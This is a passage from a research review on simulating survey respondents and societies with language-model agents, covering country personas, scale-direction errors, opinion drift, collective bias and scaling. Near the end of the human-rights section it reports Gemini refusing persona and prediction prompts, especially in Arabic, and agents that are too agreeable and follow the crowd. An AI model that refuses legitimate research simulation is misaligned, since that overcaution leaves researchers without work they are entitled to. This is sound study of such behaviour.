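Audits disagree partly because models respond to the form of a question as well as its content. Didenko and colleagues review a test by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires. People usually reject the opposite of a statement they agree with, so their scores on statements and on their opposites correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. The models tended to agree with both, so their scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81. If a questionnaire doesn't include such opposites, a model that merely tends to agree will appear to hold strong values.

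A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to its choices elsewhere. In another test from the same review, models completed a standard values questionnaire and wrote free-text responses to everyday situations. The median rank correlation between the values in the two was only 0.04. Researchers also disagree about whether multiple-choice questions make cultural differences look larger or smaller. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers became nearly random after they corrected for the order and labels of the options, while Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when models could answer freely.

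It is therefore incomplete to claim that a model "has American values" without saying which test was used. The Western lean has appeared in survey questions, category tasks and advice, so it is unlikely to come from one format alone, but its size is much less certain.

### What the country's name contributes

Chuyao Wang ran the most detailed test of how naming a persona's country affects a model's answers. It used 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question as each respondent. The full persona included 20 traits, such as country, age, education, income and political orientation. Wang then added and removed parts of the persona, mainly with Qwen, to find out which ones mattered.

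When the persona gave only sex, age and birth year, Qwen's country averages had no relation to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, while the full persona gave only 0.44. Adding education, work and income slightly lowered the correlation, and questions about income were among those that got worse. Llama also depended on the country's name, though Wang tested fewer variations with it.

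Giving personas the wrong country name made their answers worse than giving no country name. Wang gave every persona another country's name and kept the other traits the same. For questions whose scales ran in the usual direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. With the wrong name, the answers matched the country in the prompt hardly any better than the real one. The other traits still contained hints about where each person lived.

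Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The cause was mostly the answer scale. Respondents to the real survey see what the numbers mean, but for most questions the prompt gave the models only a range of numbers. If 1 means strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement, a model that treats higher numbers as more agreement will give a tolerant country a high score, which means intolerance on the survey's scale. Ten of the 11 reversed rankings came from questions with scales of this kind.

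Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by labelling the two ends of the scale in words. When the scale had only numbers, adding the country's name improved the rankings on ordinary scales and worsened them on reversed ones. With labels, it improved both, including eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison. The model already associated the countries with roughly the right attitudes. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if only one of them labelled the scale.

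Within each country, the simulated answers barely distinguished one person from another, and their median correlation with real people's answers was at most 0.028. A simple statistical model using five traits of the same people reached 0.21, so the personas contained useful information that the language models did not use. Labelling the scales raised the correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions, still well below the statistical model's 0.21. About 95% of the differences Qwen produced among people in the same country were random and changed from one run to the next.

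With the full persona, Qwen also produced differences between country averages that were only 28% as large as the real ones. Its averages were too high for all 30 countries, by 0.36 points for Finland and 1.40 for Bulgaria.

Wang estimated the averages better with a much simpler method, which took the average answer of other countries in each country's region. Its estimates were off by 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen, and were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. It ranked countries about as well as Qwen did from their names alone, with a median correlation of 0.55. Adding national income raised the correlation to 0.62. The method needs answers to the same question from nearby countries, but a European researcher will often have them.

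Some of the model's success may come from national stereotypes. Its rankings were most accurate for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, which people often discuss in public, and much less accurate for income, health and personal safety. Wang suggests that the model reproduces what people say about a country rather than what its residents say about themselves. A 2005 study that Wang cites found that people agreed on stereotypes of national character, but that these did not match the personalities psychologists measured in those countries.

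Stereotypes can also contain real information about differences between countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how similar 43 countries are in several models' internal representations with how similar their answers are in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Geographic distance alone reached 0.25, so the models predicted similarity in the survey at least as well as distance did, though some were only slightly better.

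### Do larger models do better?

Wang's two models are very small by current standards, and larger models may not share their failure to distinguish individuals. In Suchecki and Florès's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini had nearly the opposite problem, relying too heavily on the persona. The comparison is imperfect because those personas also described each person's values in detail.

The best comparison of country averages is by Wedgwood and colleagues. In 2026, they put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to each of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They did this for 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, English in Kenya, Hindi in India and Russian in Russia.

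The researchers tested four kinds of prompt. The first said that the user came from a given country, the second told the model to answer as if it came from there, the third asked it to predict how someone from there would answer, and the fourth used the local language without naming a country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to real local answers, compared with its default answers in English. Distance is measured from 0 to 1, and a negative number means that the answers moved further from the local ones.

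| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model answers as a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. The improvements were modest, with GPT-5.4's distance from the real answers falling by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question and country, which can't match the spread of answers in a divided public. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

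In three of the four models, persona prompting, the usual method in silicon sampling, was less accurate than asking for a prediction. Wang found no advantage in asking for a prediction, but compared individuals within a country, whom Qwen could hardly tell apart with either wording.

Naming the country improved predictions most for non-Western countries. Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia ranked near the top for most models, while predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States improved little. With Qwen3, naming any of those three made the predictions worse. The models' default answers were presumably much further from Jordanian answers than from British ones, so even a crude adjustment, such as making the answers more religious, would help with Jordan, while Britain requires smaller and more specific changes. The larger gain for Jordan therefore doesn't mean that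 the models understand it better than Britain.

Prompting did help most on religion. The models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and missed China's unusually high level. This seems to conflict with Wang's results, in which trust was among the best-predicted subjects. One possible reason is that trust in Europe is high in prosperous, well-governed countries, a familiar pattern that a model can apply without knowing much about each country but that does not fit China.

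### Countries as they used to be

Even an accurate description of a country goes out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict how the populations of 40 countries would divide on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. It then placed both the predictions and the real answers on the map.

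When the prompt named only the country, the models generally placed it close to its most recent survey position, but several years behind. This is much better than giving every country Western values, so current models do contain some information about many national cultures. The researchers then named the year of each survey to test whether the models could reproduce each country's changes since about 1999. The models showed too little change where values had shifted and too much where values had barely changed. They also rarely reproduced reversals, such as a country becoming more secular and then more traditional again. Reversals were uncommon in the survey data too, with at most seven in the 40 countries.

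*ChronoCulture* (2026) also finds that models tend to describe the past. It compares predictions that specify no year with surveys from different years. The newest survey was the closest match more often than any other single survey, but an earlier one was closer for more than half of the questions. The errors also vary by country. When predicting how the importance of religion had changed, Llama 3.3 70B underestimated the change in the United States, missed it in Australia, exaggerated it in South Korea and got its direction wrong in India. A researcher therefore cannot correct the predictions by moving every country forward a few years in the direction the model predicts.

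### The language of the prompt

Prompting a model in the local language might draw on more text by local people, since much of what people write in Hindi comes from India. In an early test in 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues simulated survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. *Measuring the Machine* reports that the models matched each culture better when prompted in its dominant language.

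Later results are less encouraging. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, switching from English to the local language without naming a country made three of the four models slightly less accurate. In *GYROval*, switching from English to Russian moved the average model's scores by only 3 to 4 points out of 100, far less than changing the role or topic did. Models from Russian developers showed no consistent difference from the others in how they reacted to the switch. An earlier test by some of the same researchers found much larger language effects with different questions, so it is still uncertain how much language matters.

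The effect of prompt language may also differ in direction between models. When users in Jeripity Venkata's study stated their country, switching from English to their own language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, each by about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. The prompts were machine-translated, so awkward wording could explain some of these differences.

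The prompt's language is a poor substitute for naming the country. Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans all speak Arabic but differ in their views, and an Arabic prompt alone does not specify which of them the model should simulate.

### Two cases in favour

Some researchers have had more success simulating people outside the West. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compares the answers of real people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with answers simulated by GPT-4, on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries.

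Across the full set of questions, however, the match tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states. The simulated people were also more progressive and more financially literate than real ones. This error was smaller in the Gulf states than in the United States, whereas a simple Western bias would have made it larger. GPT-4 may instead tend to give answers that sound informed and socially desirable, whichever country it represents. That would be a particular problem for a ministry trying to estimate how many citizens do not understand interest rates.

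In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja simulated members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon. A program searched the web for information about each society, and a language model turned it into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played economic games as a representative member of that society.

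In the dictator game, one player divides some money with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The researchers presented splits from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and asked the agent 100 times whether it would make or accept each one.

The profiles changed how the agents played. In the dictator game, the Machiguenga agents were willing to give nothing in 20 of 100 trials. The figure was 3 for agents representing the Aché, Paraguayan hunter-gatherers who share their catch equally, and zero for GPT-3.5 without a profile. In the ultimatum game, the Hadza agents rejected low offers more often than the Machiguenga agents did, like real Hadza, who reject low offers unusually often.

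The amounts were much less realistic. In the ultimatum game, agents in most of the simulated societies agreed most often to offer 60%, more than real people usually offer. The agents also rejected far too many offers, whereas researchers have seen few or no rejections among the real Machiguenga, Orma, Aché and Tsimané. In the dictator game, the Yanomami agents agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposed splits, which looks more like a refusal to play than a view about fairness. Nobody seems to have run these games with real Yanomami, so there is no way to check.

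González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles describe these societies from the outside, because they came from sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, mostly by Western writers. They also acknowledge that the results of the original field experiments may have been in the models' training data, in which case the agents could be repeating published findings. A fairer test would record the agents' choices before anyone ran the game with real people. The researchers recommend the method for trying out instructions and generating hypotheses before fieldwork, and the results so far do not support a more ambitious use. The method also represents each society by one typical member, so it cannot show how much people within the society differ.

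### Western answers and human rights

Making a model's answers less Western is not always an improvement. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the five models' answers to the World Values Survey conflicted with human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is". The researchers counted an answer as a violation if at least two of three judge models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) classified it as one. They checked 150 of the judgements themselves and found 91% correct.

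They concluded that less Western models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. The table lists the models from most to least Western. The second column shows how far a model's answers favour Western countries, and the columns after it give the percentage of answers that violated each human rights document.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
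|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The trade-off is weak. Under the Universal Declaration, the most Western model, GPT-3.5, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen. The reported gap of 2 to 4 points appears only in comparisons with GPT-4. Under all three regional documents, BLOOM's answers violated human rights less often than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 was also more capable than the others, and a less capable model's erratic answers will sometimes conflict with human rights by accident. Five models are too few to separate the effects of ability and culture.

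Faithfully reproducing a society's views could still conflict with respecting human rights, because some widespread views contradict those rights. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan.

Whether the model's answer is a mistake depends on what the researcher asked for. Zhou and colleagues named no country, so the model gave its own view, and "never" is the answer most people would want from an assistant. But "never" would be badly wrong as a description of public opinion in Tajikistan. A charity that used such a simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence there would conclude that the campaign was unnecessary. A researcher who accurately reports that many people tolerate violence does not endorse it, just as a pollster does not endorse survey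 answers.

Training assistants not to express harmful views may make it harder for them to play people who hold such views. This could help explain why every Singaporean that GPT-5.4 simulated in Lam and colleagues' study condemned benefit fraud completely. Asking a model to predict an answer makes it clearer that the view belongs to someone else, which may partly explain why this wording worked best for three of Wedgwood and colleagues' four models. It does not solve the problem entirely, since Gemini gave fewer usable answers when predicting than when playing a persona, largely because it refused to answer, especially in Arabic. It is also unclear how to use this wording in a simulated society, where each agent must speak as the person it represents.

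## What happens when the agents interact

When a model misrepresents one survey respondent, the mistake affects one row of data, but in a simulated society a mistake by one agent can spread to others through conversation. The agents also usually run on the same model, so their mistakes tend to go in the same direction rather than cancel out.

### Who goes first

Polarisation, new norms and the spread of a product all depend on how people differ from each other, as well as on what they are like on average. Threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, show why. In these models, each person joins an action, such as a protest, once a certain number of others have joined. Here are three groups of ten people with the same average threshold:

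| Thresholds in the group | Average | Standard deviation | How many join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Five people with 4, five with 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Five people with 0, five with 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

In the top group, the person with a threshold of 0 starts alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and so on until all ten have joined. In the middle group, everybody waits for at least four others, so nobody starts.

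A model that gives everyone a typical answer turns the top group into the middle one. A model that exaggerates the difference between two camps turns the top group into the bottom one, where half the people protest at once and the other half never do. Even one wrong threshold can change the outcome. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would join, even though the other nine thresholds were right.

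Some collective patterns depend less on variety among agents. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation in which language-model agents chose where to live and ended up segregated despite behaving much alike, as in older rule-based models. But they classify nine of the 21 papers they reviewed as studying questions for which variety matters a great deal, such as how markets move or opinions polarise. Only four of those nine studies checked both the average and the spread of their agents' behaviour.

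### Drifting towards the model's own view

Agents in a debate tend to move towards the views the model produces when it has no persona. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, with opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A Republican and a Democrat then debated one of these topics with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the problem's severity from 0 to 10 outside the conversation, so the ratings could not influence it. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different agents. The main results come from GPT-3.5, and two small open models behaved similarly.

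The third agent kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. When it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side gave up much of their original view. When it did not lean, the two partisans met near the middle. The partisans drifted in the same way when the third agent was absent.

Republican agents also became more moderate when they talked only to other Republicans, whereas research on echo chambers has found that people's views tend to grow stronger in like-minded groups. No human groups held the same debates, so this comparison cannot show how far the agents' shift differed from what people would have done.

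A further experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers a partisan agent had given to political questions. Agents running on the retrained model kept the same life stories but drifted towards the new bias.

A standard formula for how opinions change in groups helps to explain these results:

new opinion = s × (others' average opinion) + (1 − s) × anchor

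Here s is a person's openness to influence. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the anchor is the person's starting opinion, so opinions always stay within the group's starting range. If the anchor is instead the language model's own opinion, they can move outside that range. Suppose two Republican agents both rate climate change at 2, the language model's own rating is 8, and s is 0.8. The agents' ratings rise from 2 to 3.2, 4.2 and 4.9, in smaller and smaller steps, even though neither agent ever hears a different view.

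Later evidence suggests that the anchor differs between language models. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites He and colleagues' finding that agents' opinions largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the 2026 paper's own tests, this was true only of language-model families whose anchor was the starting opinion. In other families, the group's opinions moved outside their initial range. Researchers therefore can't assume that a persona's initial opinion will keep influencing it throughout a conversation.

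Opinion networks show a similar drift. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and opinions spread evenly from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A second language model then converted the reaction into a number. The 15 topics all had a known answer, such as whether global warming is real, and the researchers tested a true and a false claim about each. They also tried telling the agents to believe only information that supported their views. These are the averages over all topics for agents that kept a full record of past tweets:

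| Claim | Told to dismiss opposing information? | Average final opinion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Yes | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | No | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Yes | −0.10 | 1.52 |

The agents' opinions started with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. Without the extra instruction, most of the disagreement disappeared and the group moved towards the scientifically accurate view. This is a serious problem for studying why some people continue to deny climate change. A tendency towards accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the agents rejected false claims much more firmly than they accepted true ones. The wording, which attributed every claim to "Theory XYZ", may also have made them more sceptical.

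Chuang and colleagues think the greater disagreement under the extra instruction matches earlier opinion models, in which people who dismiss opposing evidence form separate camps. But for true claims, the average and spread of opinions are almost the same at the end as at the start. The instruction seems mainly to have stopped the agents from changing their minds, which preserves disagreement but doesn't explain how it arises. Wu and colleagues list no human data that Chuang and colleagues used to check their results.

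### Biases that appear only in groups

Testing agents one at a time can miss biases that develop when they interact. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli report that groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions without central control. The groups also developed collective biases, even when the agents showed none individually.

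For example, suppose pairs of agents try to settle on the same word, A or B. An agent with no history picks each word half the time, so a test of single agents finds no bias. The bias is in how agents react to a mismatch: those who said B switch to A 30% of the time, while those who said A switch to B only 20% of the time. Each mismatch therefore adds 0.1 users of A on average, and over many meetings A takes over.

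Wu and colleagues present the study as support for the optimists, since nobody programmed the conventions in. It is a good demonstration that such groups can organise themselves, but anyone simulating real norms would also need to know whether a human group would favour the same convention.

Agents may also be too agreeable, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite. In the social media simulator OASIS, agents followed the crowd more readily than people do. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The models cooperated far more than people do, even when the opponent betrayed them up to 30% of the time.

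Other experiments contradict this. In one, models never cooperated again after a betrayal. In another, most models used up a resource they shared with other agents. Llama 3 was also much more exploitative than Llama 2. Agreeableness therefore seems to depend on the model and the game, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

### Matching averages with too little variety

*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons between people and agents in the same social experiment. The researchers built a platform that designs and runs simulations from a plain-language description, and used it for a public goods game. Each of four players has ten tokens and can put some into a shared pot, which grows by 60% and benefits everyone. A leader contributes first, giving 2, 5 or 8 tokens, either by choice or because the rules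 require it. The researchers compared 100 simulated followers in each of the six conditions with a parallel experiment on 120 people. The paper does not name the model that ran these agents.

Across the six conditions, the average contributions of agents and people correlated at 0.915. Both gave more when the leader gave more. The simulation also correctly predicted the less obvious result that people gave more when the leader had no choice, perhaps because a leader who freely gives little looks selfish.

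The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the leader's contribution explains most of the differences between conditions. It had an effect of 0.491 on people, compared with 0.251 for whether the leader had a choice. If these are standardised effects that add up, a rule of copying the leader would correlate with the human averages at about 0.89 (0.491 ÷ √(0.491² + 0.251²)), almost as high as the agents did. The agents also behaved rather like that rule, since the leader's contribution affected them more than it affected people (0.794) and whether the leader had a choice affected them less (0.104).

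The agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that such agents are useful for studying averages and main effects, but that research on differences between people should include human participants. Those differences could decide the outcome of a longer game, because a few people who give nothing can make others stop giving. A simulation without such people would predict lasting cooperation.

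Agents may also misjudge which facts about a person matter. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys on misinformation about health, climate change and pandemic politics, with 1,571 respondents in the United States and South Korea. Each persona described one respondent's demographic traits, attitudes and personal network, such as how many people they discussed the subject with and how well those people knew one another. Models including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast then rated how strongly that person would believe false claims and how willing they would be to share them.

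| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Same, simulated people | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Same, simulated people | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Real people often share claims they don't believe, for example because the claims are funny or show which side someone is on, but the simulated people rarely did. A researcher who used them to test fact-checking would probably overestimate how much it reduces sharing, because simulated people who stop believing a claim will rarely share it.

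Among real people, personal networks helped to predict both belief in misinformation and sharing of it. In the simulated data, removing the network information made little or no difference to the predictions, while attitudes such as trust in science had far too much influence. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains a lot about the link between distrust of science and misinformation, but little about how the structure of a person's network affects belief and sharing. They found signs of this imbalance in an open training dataset, although that does not prove it caused the results.

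Part of the gap in the table comes from the method. The researchers averaged the answers of several models before calculating these figures, which removes random variation and makes answers look more predictable. Averaging cannot easily explain why networks lost their influence while attitudes kept theirs. The simulated people also never talked to each other. Interaction might add some social influence, but the agents would begin with wrong assumptions about who is susceptible.

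### A thousand agents can be one observation

Running more agents does not necessarily provide more evidence. In a survey of 1,000 separately interviewed people, chance differences mostly average out. But agents that talk to one another share a history, so an early remark that sends the conversation in an unusual direction can affect all of them.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how conversation affects identical copies of a model. Eight copies of Qwen3-122B had to divide a budget for either community grants or worker retraining. Half received a document favouring one set of priorities, and the other half received a document favouring a different set. Each half then talked among itself for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy filled in a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets.

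The table shows the average change in personality scores, summed over five traits. One control group received the documents but held no conversations. In another, each copy wrote to itself for the same number of rounds.

| Condition | Community grants | Retraining workers |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Conversation with others | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation clearly changed the copies' answers compared with the document alone, by about 0.18 points per trait. The average effect was in the same direction in five other models. But most of the change also occurred when a copy wrote alone, and the remaining difference between conversation and solitary writing could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a persona can shift during a long run, but gives less evidence of how much the other agents cause the shift. In the retraining task, conversation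 made the copies less agreeable on the test, another sign that agents do not always become more accommodating.

The statistical warning does not depend on that distinction. If ρ measures how alike agents in the same run are, beyond what chance would produce, then

effective number of observations = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The estimates of ρ ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the top of that range, eight agents count as about four independent ones. At the same ρ, 1,000 agents would count as fewer than eight. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each complete run as one observation, repeating the run many times and comparing the results with those from agents who never interact. Twenty societies of 50 agents can therefore provide much better evidence than one society of 1,000. But repeated runs only show how reliably this model produces a result, and they don't remove a bias that appears in every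 run.

### Mixing models and personalities

Running different agents on different models should help if the models have different biases, but it may not make the population human-like. In the opinion formula, five models provide at most five anchors, and the researcher decides how many agents get each one. These proportions need not match the real distribution of opinion. Wu and colleagues report that in earlier studies, groups that combined several models still concentrated on a few strategies. Mixing models is more useful as a check, since a result that appears with only one model is probably an artifact of that model.

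Giving the agents different personalities has a similar limitation. In an evacuation simulation that Wu and colleagues describe, personas produced differences between groups, but individual agents still moved in surprisingly similar ways. Krabbe and Shi (2026, *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, on forum posts and dialogues labelled by Myers–Briggs type to give them personalities. The models then played pairs of characters in scenes such as a quarrel over a face mask in a supermarket, and three other language models guessed each character's type. The trained models were no better at playing their types than the original models given a simple instruction. The judges often disagreed with one another, so the result is weak. Even perfect scores would have shown only that the types were recognisable, not that the characters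 were realistic, because judges can also recognise a caricature.

### What a simulated society is for

Critics argue that researchers mistake realistic conversation for a realistic society. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) points out that an agent can sound like a voter while deciding for reasons no voter has. Many studies support their claims with a few selected conversations and do not report how much the results vary between runs. The simulated environment can also produce the result. On social media, for example, what people see and do depends on ranking and moderation as well as on what others say, and a simulation that only passes messages between agents omits ranking and moderation.

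In one simulation on the platform of Wang, Li and colleagues, 100 agents with different tastes and politics talked to their neighbours, who gradually became more alike while about 65 distinct cultures survived. This matches the result of a well-known 1997 model by Robert Axelrod, and the researchers take it as evidence that the agents rediscovered his result without any theory to guide them. But the program made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is a central assumption of Axelrod's model. The result may therefore owe as much to that rule as to the language model.

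A different criticism would apply even if the agents were perfectly realistic. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, consider the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

share of people who adopt this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year, and 4.2% adopt in a year that starts with F at 40%. A researcher can double q to isolate the effect of imitation. Language-model agents have no such number to change. Rewriting the prompts to make agents more sociable may change several things at once. If the researcher instead tells agents to buy the product once enough friends have it, their conversations serve no purpose. Zeng and colleagues therefore rate these agents as weak for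 explaining social patterns, but well suited to role play, training and the study of arguments.

Defenders reply that a simulation can be useful without copying a population. In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) recommend using simulation to explore what might happen before running a costly experiment. Citing Wu and colleagues, they argue that researchers need not avoid false leads at this stage, because the aim is to find possibilities rather than confirm them. They also favour hybrid models, such as an epidemic model with explicit rules for infection and language-model agents that decide how to react to health advice.

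This defence is convincing when a simulation suggests something that researchers then test, as with the leader who had no choice. It works less well when a simulation suggests that something won't happen. A researcher who simulated protest with the middle group from the threshold example would see no protest in any run and might never test the idea on people. Missing variety can make a simulation miss real possibilities as well as produce false ones, and later experiments correct only the false ones. Hybrids make the rules easier to inspect, but if all the agents react to health advice in the same way, the simulated epidemic will still be wrong.

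How much validation a simulation needs therefore depends on its use. The following requirements combine the recommendations of Wu and colleagues, Li and Tao, Taillandier and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues:

| Use | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and role play | The conversations are believable and useful | Ratings by participants and experts |
| Looking for possible mechanisms | The result survives irrelevant changes and disappears without its supposed cause | Many runs with different wording, models and speaking orders, then a test on people |
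| Reproducing a social pattern | Both the agents and the collective result match reality, including the spread | Human data on individuals and on groups |
| Comparing policies or forecasting | A change has the same effect in the simulation as in reality | Real outcomes that the model cannot have read about |

Forecasting is the hardest case because a model's training data may already include the outcome of a past event. Wu and colleagues note that removing names and dates from the prompt does not reliably solve this problem, since the model can often identify the event from the remaining details.

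## Whether larger models, interviews and fine-tuning restore diversity

Many of the failures described so far were found in small or older models, or with prompts that give only a few facts about each person, so they may be temporary. Larger models might be more faithful, fuller descriptions of each person might bring back individual differences, and training on real people's answers might restore the variety that assistant training removes.

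### Larger models

On many tasks, a model's errors shrink predictably as its developer spends more computation on training. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested whether this also holds for simulating people. They compared 85 base models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. All had the same design and learned from the same collection of web text, so they differed only in their size and amount of training. The computing budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. For each budget, the researchers found the best balance between model size and amount of text, then fitted a line through the best models:

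log(loss) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

The loss measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the human data, and β is the exponent that relates the loss to compute. If β is −0.25, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56.

The models had three tasks. For the World Values Survey, they predicted how people who shared seven traits, such as country, age and religiosity, would divide on a question. For Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments written out as text, they predicted each participant's next choice. For Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same people since 1986, they predicted each person's 2019 answers from their earlier ones.

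The loss fell steadily on all three tasks. Compute explained 97% of its variation for the experiments, 88% for the long-running survey and 85% for opinions. Nobody had trained these models to simulate people, so they must have learned to do it from ordinary web text.

The controlled models are too weak for practical use, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 public base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Because these models differ in much more than size, they gave each one a single score for general ability, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and checked how well the score predicted the model's success at simulation.

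Models' general ability explained 60% of the differences in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. A likely reason is that training text covers some countries more than others. Simulation quality followed general ability more closely for countries whose ten largest cities were named more often in a sample of web text (a rank correlation of 0.8).

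Scale still helped with Myanmar among the controlled models, where the loss fell clearly with compute (a slope of −0.25). But a developer can release a model that does better on all the usual tests and is no better at simulating people there. The lowest error among the 35 models was also about twice as large for Myanmar as for India (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.48 against 0.23).

Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much compute could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero, which is probably far too optimistic. They subtract 0.25 from the error for every tenfold increase in compute. Under the formula above, each tenfold increase would instead shrink the error by the same proportion, so 83 times as much compute would still leave about a third of it. The estimate also applies a trend from very small models to much larger ones, and the researchers warn against treating such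 figures as precise forecasts.

On the long-running survey, the best model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly. Raising this by five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much compute, and the projected limit is 77%. Training Yi took about 7,000 times as much compute as training the largest controlled model, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

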